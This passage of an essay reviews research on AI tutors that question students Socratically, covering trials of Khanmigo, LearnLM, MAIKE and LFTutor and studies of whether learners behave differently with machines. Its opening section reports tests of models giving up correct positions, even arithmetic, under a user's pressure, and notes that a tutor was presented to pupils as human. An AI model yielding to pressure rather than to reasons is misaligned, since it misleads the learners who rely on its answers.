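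### Whether holding a line takes beliefs

Sokol and colleagues count a model as holding a claim if it endorses the claim, gives reasons for it and draws conclusions from it. This does not assume that models have beliefs as people do. They then ask whether models protect some claims more than others, as people do. Wittgenstein's example was "I have hands", which nobody gives up after losing an argument with a sceptic, because it helps settle what counts as a good argument. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models they tested treated even arithmetic like any other claim, defending it only for as long as they had a reply.

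The questioner in an elenchus has to keep track of what the student said and maintain that her claims conflict, but it does not have to defend a view of its own about courage or lying. Software can do part of the questioner's job without having beliefs. A saved list of the student's commitments does not change when she pleads, and neither does the limit on help in Pisan's tutor.

But a good questioner must also be open to persuasion. Suppose the student who thinks that only hurtful lies are wrong says that her friend's denial did hurt her, because she went on trusting someone she shouldn't have. That reason removes the contradiction, and a questioner that kept pressing her would be ignoring her answer. Suppose instead she says that her teacher told her the three claims were fine, or that she has had a horrible day. The contradiction is then still there, however kindly the questioner puts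 it. The questioner has to give way to reasons but not to pressure, and the two can be hard to tell apart, as when a student defends a mistake in physics with terms from relativity.

Neither pressure test measures this. Kasneci and Kasneci's students never have a good point, and Sokol and colleagues deliberately left out evidence, so a model that never changed its position would get a perfect score on both. A better test would mix good replies with bad ones. Some philosophers would say that a model that passed it had beliefs in the only sense that matters, and Matusov, who thinks that a position needs a living body behind it, would say that it had none, but the student would face the same questions either way.

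It would still matter to a teacher whether the model stayed firm outside the cases it was trained on. Sokol and colleagues make this their criterion for future models, whose resistance should extend to claims and kinds of pressure they have not met in training. A teacher can test this on a small scale by defending a mistake in her own subject with the excuses her pupils actually use, then giving the model a good argument to see whether it changes its reply.

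## Whether students learn more from being questioned by an AI

A tutor may find a student's mistake and press her on it without teaching her anything, so only trials with real students can show whether she learns. A test taken without the AI is a much better measure of learning than her performance during tutoring. The tutor's questions break a problem into manageable steps, so she may do very well with that help and be unable to solve similar problems the next day. Researchers also have to compare her score with the scores of people who learned in some other way. The choice of comparison matters a great deal, because a tutor that asks questions could easily beat a chatbot that hands out answers and still do no better than a textbook.

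### Compared with no AI

A trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 shows why the unaided test matters. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty mathematics classes. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used the same chatbot with extra instructions, which teachers had helped to write, to give hints one step at a time. The instructions also included the correct solutions so that the chatbot would not make up its own.

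Dolan (2026) describes the four 90-minute sessions in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. In each one, the teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised with whatever help their group had, and then everyone took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and pupils with the guarded one scored 127% higher. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the guarded one scored about the same.

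So the guarded tutor removed the harm but added no measurable gain over the textbook, even though its pupils had more than doubled their practice marks. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering", and a better tutor might do more. The ordinary chatbot was also poor by current standards. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and many pupils copied its mistakes. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but pupils who copied its answers would still not have practised.

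The guarded tutor did no more than withhold answers and guide pupils towards solutions that the teachers had written. The exam tested whether pupils could solve similar problems. Nobody asked what a pupil believed about the mathematics or tried to show her that two of her beliefs conflicted.

Hamsa and Osbert Bastani later helped to run a five-month trial in which the tutor adapted the difficulty of practice problems to each pupil. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies of AI tutoring, reports that these pupils did better on an unaided final exam than pupils who worked through a fixed sequence. The gain came from choosing the next problem well, which a tutor can do without asking Socratic questions.

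Longer use does not seem to help much either. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in daily remedial mathematics lessons at 18 American middle schools. Standardised test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, which would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about three others. Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, which use no generative AI, produce a gain of about 0.10 at the same level of use. Human tutoring averaged 0.32 in a review of 36 studies.

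The likely reason is that pupils hardly used Khanmigo. Nearly all of them tried it, but they turned to it in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one or two words or a click on a suggested prompt. An elenchus would also fail with a respondent who, unlike Laches and Nicias, had not agreed to be questioned, and who gave one-word answers and left when she liked.

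### Compared with a chatbot that answers

The Turkish trial also compared two chatbots, and the guarded one did clearly better because its users did not fall behind on the exam. A smaller trial was less encouraging. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi randomised 122 students aged 14 to 18 at two high schools. For problem-solving and writing tasks, some used a Socratic chatbot that guided them in small steps to encourage critical thinking, and others used a chatbot without this feature. The Socratic group interacted with the AI considerably more but did not learn significantly more, and a larger share of them found it unhelpful. After losing access to the AI, students generally struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations.

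The null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if Blasco and Charisi had split all 122 students evenly between the two chatbots, they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about half a standard deviation or more. That is larger than the average effect of human tutoring, so a Socratic chatbot could have been as good as a decent human tutor without showing a significant advantage. The finding about engagement is more useful. It is a reason not to treat long, lively conversations as a sign of learning, which is tempting because software can easily count messages. Adak and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a tutor called Ruffle&Riley engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant advantage in short-term learning.

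The Socratic chatbot in this trial also guided students instead of examining them. The algebra student got small steps towards an answer when she forgot to multiply the 4.

### Compared with a human teacher

The best comparison with human tutors is a British trial on Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the results for 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. Pupils who got the first question on a topic wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The platform chose at random whether the tutor was a person or Google's LearnLM model, and human tutors checked every message the model drafted.

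Pupils then tried the same question again. They got it right 65.4% of the time after a hint, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 93.0% after a chat with LearnLM. Tutoring worked better than hints, but these figures are weak evidence of lasting learning, since the pupils had just discussed that question. The first question on the next topic is a better test, because pupils answered it without help. Those tutored by LearnLM got it right 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% for those with human tutors and 56.2% for those who had only seen hints.

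The 5.5-point lead over human tutors could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers, from Google and Eedi, put the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%. But they tested LearnLM together with human tutors who could rewrite anything it drafted. The tutors sent 74.4% of its messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, so LearnLM clearly did most of the tutoring. But they rewrote many of the other messages when a pupil was losing patience, and those pupils might have given up if LearnLM had been unsupervised.

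This tutor came closer to an elenchus than the others in that it worked from the misconception behind a pupil's answer. Eedi links each wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with a particular misconception, and LearnLM was given an explanation of that misconception and told to help the pupil find the mistake herself. One human tutor said that she used to try to work out the pupil's misconception on her own, but that after supervising LearnLM she asked things like "what made you think that was the answer?", which a pupil answers by stating a belief. The rest of the exchange still depended on an answer key, since the tutor already knew which belief was wrong.

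The other well-known comparison with human teaching is *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, published by Greg Kestin and colleagues in 2025. They randomised students in a Harvard undergraduate physics course between an AI tutor and an active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The students taught by the AI learned more in less time and reported more engagement and motivation, according to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. Adak and colleagues count the trial among those in which AI tutoring worked because its designers had planned the teaching carefully. The trial compared two complete lessons, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from questions and how much from working alone at one's own pace.

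### Questions against explanations

In these trials, the tutor that asked questions also differed in other ways from the tutor it was compared with. A 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues better isolated the effect of questioning. People judged whether statements were logically sound, with feedback from an AI. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that they spotted flawed statements more accurately when the feedback took the form of questions than when the AI explained the flaw. Because people had the questions in front of them while they judged, the result shows that questions helped them think at that moment, but not that they judged better afterwards without the AI.

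Asher and colleagues tested what happens afterwards, and they expected the questions to lose. They announced their predictions in advance: Socratic tutoring would take much longer than explanations and teach no more. They recruited 400 adults in the United States who had all failed the same problem, in which a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular field beside a river and needs none along the bank. The equation is x + 2y = 200. Everyone then practised on three other fences, one with a gate, one with internal dividers and one made of materials with different prices. After each attempt people received one of four kinds of feedback:

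- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a diagram and a ready-made explanation
- the same, plus two or three sentences from an AI about the particular mistake they had made
- a conversation with an AI tutor that had instructions to withhold the answer and ask a series of smaller questions, and that gave the answer after six replies if the person had not found it.

The final test came straight afterwards, without help, and the researchers excluded people whose typing suggested that they had used an AI to cheat.

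| Feedback during practice | Harder versions of the practised problems | The river problem again, reworked | Several difficulties combined | Minutes spent practising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Ready-made explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Explanation of the person's own mistake | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic conversation | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

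On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 points (0.24 standard deviations) above the average of the two explanation groups. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .048), so a repeat might not find it. The Socratic group had no advantage on the other two kinds of problem. On the hardest kind, people who had seen only the correct equation did slightly better than everyone else, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

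A bigger difficulty is that the Socratic group practised for about six and a half minutes longer, enough time for the others to have done nearly three more problems. Asher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their tutor made people try again, broke the problem into smaller pieces, commented on their mistakes and encouraged them. Any of these might have produced the gain. The researchers suggest testing a version with questions written in advance, and another that only makes people retry until they are right, which needs no language model.

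The tutor did get people to the right answer after 131 of their 206 mistakes. One conversation shows how close this kind of tutoring comes to an elenchus and where it falls short. On a problem about a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, a participant wrote x + 2y = 500, believing that a gate removes one whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just a 10-foot section of it. The participant immediately understood and wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

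That question more or less gave away the answer, much as Socrates' diagonal did. The tutor could instead have refuted the belief using only the participant's own claims, by asking how much fence their equation leaves out if x is 100 feet. The answer is 100 feet, so the gate would have to be 100 feet wide, but the participant had already read that it was 10. They would then have known that something in their reasoning was wrong before getting any hint about what it was. No trial has compared the two kinds of question, although this would be easy to do in mathematics.

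### An essay tutor that questions claims

Unlike a mathematics tutor, a tutor for questions like the one Laches faced would have no answer key. Favero and colleagues built MAIKE for this kind of work, as a chatbot that questions pupils about their own argumentative essays without writing any part of them. They tried it in June and July 2026 with 65 pupils, mostly about 17 years old, at four Swiss secondary schools. All were taking Theory of Knowledge, an International Baccalaureate course on how people know things. Each pupil wrote an essay alone on the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?" and then revised it for about an hour with a chatbot.

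MAIKE runs on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, and calls it many times for separate tasks:

1. It labels each part of the essay as the main position, a claim, a premise or a rebuttal, judges each part strong or weak, and picks out the two weakest. It also rates the whole essay for logic, for persuasiveness and for its treatment of opposing views. The pupil never sees these judgments.
2. Four sets of instructions produce eight questions between them. One set aims at weak passages and quotes them, and the other three aim at the essay as a whole.
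3. A separate call picks one question, preferring one that bears on a diagnosed weakness and that the pupil can answer without looking anything up.
4. The pupil and MAIKE discuss it in "Think" mode. After each message MAIKE updates a record of what she seems to understand, what she may have misunderstood and which issues are still open. It then drafts three replies and selects the one that best responds to what she has just said.
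5. In "Write" mode it asks how she will change the essay. She writes the change herself.
6. When she resubmits, it compares the two versions and starts again.

Favero and colleagues invent an example in which a pupil writes that AI makes learning easier, because it gives answers quickly and getting the right answer means we have learned. MAIKE asks, "How does getting the right answer show that you have learned?" The pupil replies that maybe it only shows she copied it. MAIKE asks what would show more, and she suggests explaining why the answer works and solving a similar problem without AI. She then rewrites her sentence to say so.

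This is much closer to Socrates than any of the mathematics tutors. MAIKE starts from the pupil's own claim, and the pupil supplies the counterexample and then repairs the claim, as Laches did when he narrowed courage from endurance to wise endurance. But MAIKE looks for weakly supported claims rather than the conflicting claims that an elenchus exposes. A pupil might write in one paragraph that people learn only by struggling, and in another that AI improves learning by removing the struggle. Both claims could be well supported. MAIKE has no label for a contradiction, so it would raise this one only if one of its question-writing calls happened to catch it.

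Two of the other conditions are also unmet. MAIKE moves on after five exchanges in each mode, or sooner if the pupil presses a button, so she can leave any question she dislikes. It does not ask whether she believes what she has written, and pupils often defend whichever side is easier to argue.

The comparison group used a chatbot with the same model, screen and two modes as MAIKE. The chatbot had also been told not to write the essay or supply answers, but it lacked MAIKE's diagnosis, stock of questions and record of the pupil. The trial therefore compares an elaborate questioning tutor with a simple one that also withholds answers. It cannot show whether either is better than writing alone.

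Favero and colleagues left out three pupils who hardly attempted the task, and analysed the other 62.

| | MAIKE (30 pupils) | Simple chatbot (32 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' messages about ideas | 56% | 44% |
| Pupils' messages about wording, placement or procedure | 32% | 44% |
| Edits after which the pupil ended that round of discussion | 63% | 80% |
| Essays with a higher overall score at the end | 40% | 41% |
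| Essays with a lower overall score at the end | 0% | 9% |
| Essays with a higher score for logic | 17% | 34% |

MAIKE's users talked more about their arguments than the simple chatbot's users did, and were more likely to return to the discussion after making a change. But their essays did not improve more often, and the simple chatbot's users improved in logic twice as often, even though MAIKE is meant to question reasoning.

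With so few pupils, each one counts for about three percentage points. By the usual statistical calculation, the true difference in the share of improved essays could be anywhere from about 25 points in MAIKE's favour to about 25 points against it, so the trial is too small to show whether MAIKE is very useful or harmful. All three essays that got worse were in the other group, but this would happen about 13% of the time if MAIKE made no difference. Even the difference in what pupils talked about, the clearest finding, was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

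The scoring adds to the uncertainty. Two teachers marked the essays without knowing which chatbot a pupil had used or which draft came first. They agreed no better than chance on two of the five qualities they marked, the use of evidence and the fair treatment of other positions, and Favero and colleagues dropped both. Fair treatment of other positions is perhaps the quality that Socratic questioning is most likely to improve.

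Favero and colleagues put more weight on a pattern within the MAIKE group. Pupils who more often discussed an idea and then made a substantial change to the essay tended to gain more marks. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With the simple chatbot it was −0.14. They think a tutor should therefore help pupils use ideas from the conversation in their essays. That seems sensible, and logs they cite from more than 14,000 pupils suggest that this step is easy to skip, since about half the pupils changed nothing after receiving feedback from an AI. But the link with marks was one of thirteen patterns that they examined, and testing that many will often turn up something by chance. Pupils who use ideas from a discussion in their essays may also simply be better writers, whoever questions them.

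The main gap in the evidence on whether pupils learn is the lack of an unaided test at the end. Pupils wrote the first draft alone and the last one with a chatbot, and nobody asked them to write another essay later. Nobody asked whether they had changed their minds about AI and learning either, and the marks could not have shown this. A pupil who realised during the hour that she did not know what learning is might well have handed in a worse essay, full of qualifications. The teachers would have given her a lower mark, even though Socrates wanted his questions to lead people to that kind of realisation.

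Favero and colleagues mention two other 2026 studies of people learning English that are more favourable to questioning. In the first, by Li-Jen Wang, students who used an assistant that only asked questions improved more than students who got the usual feedback from classmates and teachers at using evidence and answering counterarguments, but not at stating a position. The questions came from a fixed list, so the assistant could not have examined what a particular student believed. The second, by Ehsan Namaziandost and Mark Feng Teng, found that a Socratic chatbot improved critical thinking and argument more than an ordinary chatbot or no AI did. It also led to larger changes in students' epistemic beliefs, meaning their ideas about what knowledge is and how certain it can be. Studies rarely measure these beliefs, which are closer than essay marks to what Socrates cared about.

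### Arguing with people about fallacies

MAIKE never tells a pupil that she is wrong, but LFTutor does, because it is meant to teach people to notice logical fallacies, which are persuasive arguments with flawed reasoning. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses examples from US presidential debates. LFTutor's task is to convince someone who accepts a fallacious argument that the argument does not work.

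Shi and colleagues use the running example of an argument that Person A is not a suitable candidate because A's friend has been involved in scandals. They follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in dividing arguments into three parts. Here the claim is that A is unsuitable, the grounds are the friend's scandals, and the warrant is the unstated assumption connecting them, that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. The flaw is in the warrant, so it would be pointless for a tutor to argue about whether the scandals had happened.

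LFTutor handles each reply from the student in four steps:

1. It compares the reply with a list of points on which the two have already disagreed. If the student is repeating an old argument, it asks for a new one.
2. Otherwise it works out what the reply needs. The student may be asking for clarification, may have given no evidence, may have left out the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, or may have given a complete argument with a flaw in it.
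3. It picks one strategy to match. It can explain, ask for evidence, challenge the assumption or refute the argument, and it tries them in that order.
4. It writes a reply, and another model checks that the reply follows the strategy. If not, it rewrites it.

In the example, the student argues that the friend must have influenced A because the two are close. LFTutor asks for a case in which the friend's actions harmed A's performance.

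Shi and colleagues first tested the tutor with GPT-4o playing a stubborn student, running a thousand conversations for each version. Another model checked the conversations for eight faults, such as wandering off the subject, never asking for evidence or giving in. On average, an ordinary GPT-4o tutor avoided the faults 31% of the time, compared with 62% for the same tutor when warned about them and 85% for LFTutor. The gap was widest in asking for evidence, which LFTutor did in 96% of conversations and the ordinary tutor in 11%. LFTutor also kept to its position in 88% of conversations, compared with 9% for the ordinary tutor.

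They then recruited 20 people, each of whom argued with both LFTutor and the ordinary tutor for five to ten rounds and rated them from 1 to 5. LFTutor scored higher on holding its position (3.10 against 1.75), asking for evidence (4.20 against 2.65) and helpfulness (4.15 against 3.35). These differences are large for such a small group. But the ordinary tutor was fairly easy to beat because it lacked the warning that had doubled its score in the simulated test. Shi and colleagues chose this version because it resembles the chatbots people normally use.

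The experiment did not test the 20 people on a fresh argument, without a tutor, before and after the session to see whether they had become better at finding the flaw. It also did not report how many still thought the original argument was sound at the end. People's own ratings of how helpful a tutor was are a poor substitute, since students in the Turkish trial misjudged how much they had learned.

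Of the studies here, the one by Shi and colleagues comes closest to meeting the sincerity rule. They picked two debate passages that the participants had voted logically valid, so people were mostly defending what they thought. The participants also argued less consistently than GPT-4o did when it played the student, and an elenchus needs flaws of that sort. They used a wider range of tactics, while the simulated student repeated one logical line. A tutor that looks for contradictions would therefore find more to work with in real people than in the simulations that developers use to test it.

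LFTutor makes little use of this inconsistency. It keeps a list of earlier disagreements only to catch repetition, and none of its four strategies is to show a student that she has contradicted herself. It asked the student in the example for evidence, which invites her to look for some. Suppose it had instead asked whether a good teacher should lose her job because her brother has been convicted of fraud. If the student said no, she would have rejected the assumption that her argument about Person A depends on, and she would have had to explain what makes a candidate different or give the argument up.

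LFTutor is also a poor model of a questioner who is open to persuasion. Its evaluation counts any change in the tutor's position as a fault, on the assumption that the passage contains a fallacy and the student is wrong to defend it. But a student might reply that the candidate gave the friend a job and defended him after the scandal came out. The friend's conduct would then be relevant to the candidate's judgment, and the argument would no longer be a fallacy, but LFTutor would still get its best score for refusing to agree.

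### What nobody has measured

Adak and colleagues rank the 88 studies in their survey by the strongest claim about students that each could support. In 76 of them, researchers had at least judged the quality of the teaching. Only 10 measured what people learned, and only one tested whether they could apply it to something new or still knew it later. Adak and colleagues add that researchers have concentrated on mathematics, programming and other subjects where right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. Trials of this kind could not have detected most of what the elenchus is supposed to do.

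Socrates wanted to bring people to aporia, where they find out that they know less than they thought. Where researchers measured confidence, though, the tutors mostly raised it. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than the others, but their results were similar. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high-achieving pupils who used AI were too optimistic. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the Socratic group felt much better prepared than the explanation groups, and on the practised skills they were right. That is a good result for teaching those skills, but a successful elenchus might lower students' confidence and leave their test scores unchanged. Researchers could record such a drop with Bo and colleagues' scale, on which students rated statements from certainly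 false to certainly true, but they would also need to see whether the student then looked for an answer or just felt worse.

Lasting changes in belief are harder to measure. The student who thought that only hurtful lies are wrong could resolve her contradiction in several ways, and a marker could not call any of them the right answer. But researchers could measure whether her beliefs are consistent. A month after the conversation, they could ask her, without AI help, to state her view of lying and judge five new cases, then count how many of her verdicts agreed with that view. A second group could read the diary example as a paragraph instead of being questioned about it. If both groups did equally well, the questioning would have added nothing to the example.

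The habit of self-examination would take longest to test. MAIKE's instructions include the principle that the final aim is for the pupil to take over the questioning and question herself. Vygotsky would also predict this if a child can learn her mother's questions. Favero and colleagues say future trials should have pupils write again later without AI. A marker could then count the objections each pupil raised, unprompted, against her own view and check whether she answered them.

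Such a trial would have to be large. By Benson's count, Socrates examined 21 people's claims to wisdom, and only two of them accepted that they were ignorant and went on with the inquiry. If an AI did as well with a group the size of MAIKE's, about three pupils would do the same.

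## Whether it matters to the student that nobody is there

Socrates' respondents mind being refuted. In the *Gorgias* they have an audience and reputations to protect. Levy points out in *Socrates vs. Callicles* that Socrates even ridicules the two younger ones, Polus and Callicles. A student refuted by a chatbot has no audience and can close the window. Whether or not dialogue requires a person, she may behave differently when she thinks nobody is there.

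### Shame in the *Gorgias*

In Plato's *Sophist*, a visitor to Athens compares refutation to a purge. Knowledge does the patient no good until someone refutes him and he "from refutation learns modesty". The Greek word translated as modesty is also the ordinary word for shame, so on this account the discomfort is part of the treatment.

Shame can also spoil a refutation. The blog post *Shame in the Gorgias* (2020) follows it through the dialogue. Polus says that Gorgias contradicted himself only because he was ashamed to say what he really thought. Socrates then refutes Polus, who denies that doing wrong is worse than suffering it but concedes that it is more shameful. Callicles complains that shame defeated them both. When Socrates draws embarrassing consequences from Callicles' claim that pleasure and the good are the same, Callicles sticks to it to avoid contradicting himself. Socrates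 objects that they cannot search for the truth together if Callicles says things he doesn't think. Later Socrates begs him, in the name of friendship, not to answer with whatever comes into his head.

If Polus is right about Gorgias, the fear of looking foolish led both Gorgias and Callicles to break the sincerity rule. A student alone with a machine has less to fear. The student who thinks only hurtful lies are wrong might tell a chatbot that she lied to her mother last week and felt fine about it, which would be a better premise than any invented story about a diary. But she also has less reason to care how the argument comes out. She can leave, or say things she doesn't mean, like the blogger who started contradicting themselves to provoke ChatGPT. The same student might start out franker and still feel less bound by the conclusion.

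### Believing that a person is answering

Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz (2007) tested the effect of the belief alone that a person is there, in *The Mere Belief of Social Interaction Improves Learning*. They gave 35 college students a page to read about how the body produces a fever. Each student then played the children's game Operation with a young woman called Alyssa, who was secretly working for the experimenters, and put on a virtual reality headset that showed a figure sitting across a table. The experimenters told some students that Alyssa was controlling the figure and the others that a computer was. The students read nine questions aloud to the figure, and in both groups a program played the same recorded answers.

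On a test afterwards, students who thought they had been talking to Alyssa averaged 1.2 points out of 2 per question, and the others 0.98. The Alyssa group had the same advantage on six questions that had not come up in the headset. *Learning from Avatars and Agents in Virtual Reality Environments* describes two further studies by Okita and colleagues. In the first study, only the Alyssa group had a figure that looked and sounded like the woman the students had met. The second study removed that difference, and the gap became clearer.

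In the third study, 19 students pressed a button to tell Alyssa to answer instead of reading the questions aloud, believing she had read each question herself. They did well on facts but not on applying what they had learned, such as explaining why a dry nose might mean a dog has a fever. Okita and colleagues suggest that it helps to believe one is acting towards another person, and that merely listening to a person is not enough. Measurements of sweat on the students' skin fit this idea, since those who read aloud were most aroused as they finished reading the question, before they heard any answer.

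A respondent in an elenchus is always acting towards the questioner, by asserting, conceding or taking something back. If Okita and colleagues are right, knowing that nobody is there would therefore weaken an elenchus more than a lecture. But their students read out other people's questions about fever, so none of their own beliefs were at stake. In 2007 a talking computer also meant one that played recordings, whereas a student today knows that the program is composing a reply to her.

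Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested the same idea with a language model. They had 148 adults learn to draw by writing code, and Claude Sonnet 4 commented on everyone's work at four points. One group got the comments within seconds and knew that an AI had written them. The other two groups waited a minute. One of them also knew that the comments came from an AI, but the researchers told the other they came from a human teaching assistant.

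People who believed the assistant was real worked about 28% longer than the AI group that waited as long. Waiting alone did not make people work longer. An earlier pilot, also called *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), found a much larger effect in 25 adults, but it did not separate the effect of the label from that of the wait.

However, 23 of the 50 people in the third group did not believe in the assistant. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew they were dealing with an AI, and 26% said they had skimmed the comments, against 7% to 10% in the other groups. Once the researchers split the group by belief, they were no longer comparing randomly assigned people. They also asked about belief at the end, when people who had enjoyed the lesson might have been more likely to say yes. The believers and doubters did match on experience and on their earlier opinions of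 AI, which makes this less likely. Still, over the whole group the doubters' losses roughly cancelled the believers' gains, and the 28% difference missed the strict threshold Morris and Maes set in advance. Glessmer (2026), a blogger on teaching, complains that people on LinkedIn "absolutely overstate" what the work shows about the future of learning.

Whether a person is there and whether the student thinks so are separate matters, and studies combine them in different ways.

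| | Student thinks a person is answering | Student thinks a machine is answering |
|---|---|---|
| **A person answers** | Vu and colleagues: "human" tutor | Vu and colleagues: "AI" tutor |
| **A machine answers** | Okita and colleagues: "Alyssa"; Morris and Maes: "teaching assistant"; LearnLM on Eedi | Okita and colleagues: computer; Morris and Maes: AI; Khanmigo |

Comparing two cells in the same row isolates the effect of believing the tutor is a person, and comparing two in the same column isolates the effect of having a real person. A pupil who switches from a human tutor to Khanmigo moves diagonally, changing both, so if she does worse, nobody can tell which change caused it.

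The LearnLM trial on Eedi belongs in the bottom left cell because Eedi presented the tutor to pupils as human (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). LearnLM's good results there are therefore no evidence of how hard pupils would have tried for a tutor they knew was a machine.

### Talking to something that cannot judge

None of these experiments measured candour. The nearest evidence is in Vu, Shi and Hsu's *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026). One of the researchers tutored 27 computer science students by text chat, in two sessions of about half an hour each. The students had to explain in plain English what short Python programs do. They believed one tutor was human and the other an AI. To explain the time the "AI" took to type, the researchers said they had slowed it down so that students could reflect.

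Five students said they felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor. One explained that with an AI, "I feel like I could make so many mistakes and it ...". Another did not want to overwhelm the human tutor with questions but was happy to send the AI several at once. The pressure also helped a third student, who said that knowing there was a human made them try harder.

Seven students explained themselves more fully to the "AI", because they thought a human would work out what they meant. This would help a questioner in an elenchus, who has to argue from what the respondent has actually said. But three students did the opposite. One of them organised their thoughts before writing to the human, but expected the AI to do it for them. Fourteen said they had behaved the same with both tutors.

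A student who expects something from a partner can also be disappointed. One student opened the session with the human tutor by saying, "I'm ready for my first problem o captain my captain". The tutor kept to the script instead of playing along. The student found this frustrating, and said it was less frustrating to imagine that the tutor had been an AI.

These are a few students' reports of their own behaviour, and Vu and colleagues did not check whether everyone believed the labels, though several students remarked that the human sounded like an AI. Morris and Maes found no difference between their groups in how far people felt watched or judged, which counts against the idea that machines reduce shame. But a beginner's drawing of a house or a misread Python loop gives little cause for shame, whatever the label.

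Shame should matter more when a student's views could make people think badly of her. Western University's essay *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* mostly argues against AI teachers, but it allows that a student who is embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a judgmental teacher may be better off asking an AI than visiting the internet forum where people usually discuss it. Some of the Australian students who rehearsed arguments on a model gave a similar reason, that they would not look bad in front of classmates.

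Researchers could test candour directly by collecting students' views on lying in an anonymous questionnaire, then having the same tutor question them all, telling some students that the tutor is human and others that it is an AI. They could then count how many in each group stated the view they had written down.

### Playing along, or leaving

When pupils stop caring about a conversation, their messages should show it. Oreopoulos and Low classified the messages that pupils at 16 Tennessee schools sent to Khanmigo, which withholds answers, during the second year of the trial described in the previous section.

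| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk", or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off the subject | 9.3% |

Many pupils tried to talk Khanmigo into giving them the correct answers, according to the education news site Chalkbeat. One told the tutor to hand over the answer, adding, "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again". Another asked for an essay on the history of pizza.

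Pupils do all this to human teachers too, and the researchers had no record of how the same pupils behaved with a human tutor. Oreopoulos and Low also point out that a bare answer may be what a Socratic tutor has asked for. By their classification, much of what the slave boy says in the *Meno* would count as bare answers, although he was following the argument. It is more telling that pupils wrote anything at all in only 17% of mistake sessions. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, so pupils no longer had to click on it, but the researchers detected no change in how often pupils used it.

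They suggest that "human attention" may be "the key ingredient" in personalised learning. A trial with an AI reading tutor gives some reason for doubt. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that some children worked on their own while others had a specially trained person to motivate them and help with the technology. The helper was a member of the after-school staff in one district and an older pupil who read well in the other. According to the Overdeck Family Foundation, the children with a helper used the tutor for one more minute a week in one district and 4.4 more minutes in the other. Almost half of the children who worked alone never used it.

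The reading tutor was not Socratic, and the helper did not ask the questions. A child who wants to please the helper can do it by sitting at the screen, whatever she types. In the *Gorgias*, the respondent might disappoint the same person who is examining him. So the trial is evidence against adding a cheerful adult to a tutor that children dislike, but it does not show whether they would have answered an adult's questions more readily.

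Khan writes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the first version improved learning less than many had hoped. Khan Academy has since changed the tutor so that it asks pupils how they arrived at an answer without waiting for them to ask for help, though they can still decline to reply. This is the right question to start an elenchus, but a pupil who sees no reason to ask a machine for help may also see no reason to explain her thinking to it.

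### Why students say they prefer a teacher

Nahar (2025) asked 14 final-year business students at the University of Greater Manchester about a chatbot that gave Socratic feedback on drafts of their coursework. The students found it useful for spotting gaps in their knowledge, and said it engaged them more deeply with their work than chatbots that just give answers. But they preferred feedback from their tutor.

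One focus group of fourteen people can show very little about students in general. If ten of them had preferred the tutor, the share among all such students could have been anywhere from about 42% to 92%, even if Nahar had picked the fourteen at random from thousands. People in a focus group also hear one another's answers, and may hesitate to tell a lecturer that they prefer a chatbot. The coursework counted towards their degrees, so they had a good reason to want the opinion of someone who knew how the department would mark it, whether or not they cared about human company.

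A much larger survey by Michael Henderson and colleagues had similar results. It had 6,960 relevant respondents at four Australian universities, according to Student Voice's *Students use generative AI for feedback but trust teachers more*. According to Vu and colleagues' summary, students generally found both AI and teacher feedback helpful but trusted their teachers' feedback substantially more.

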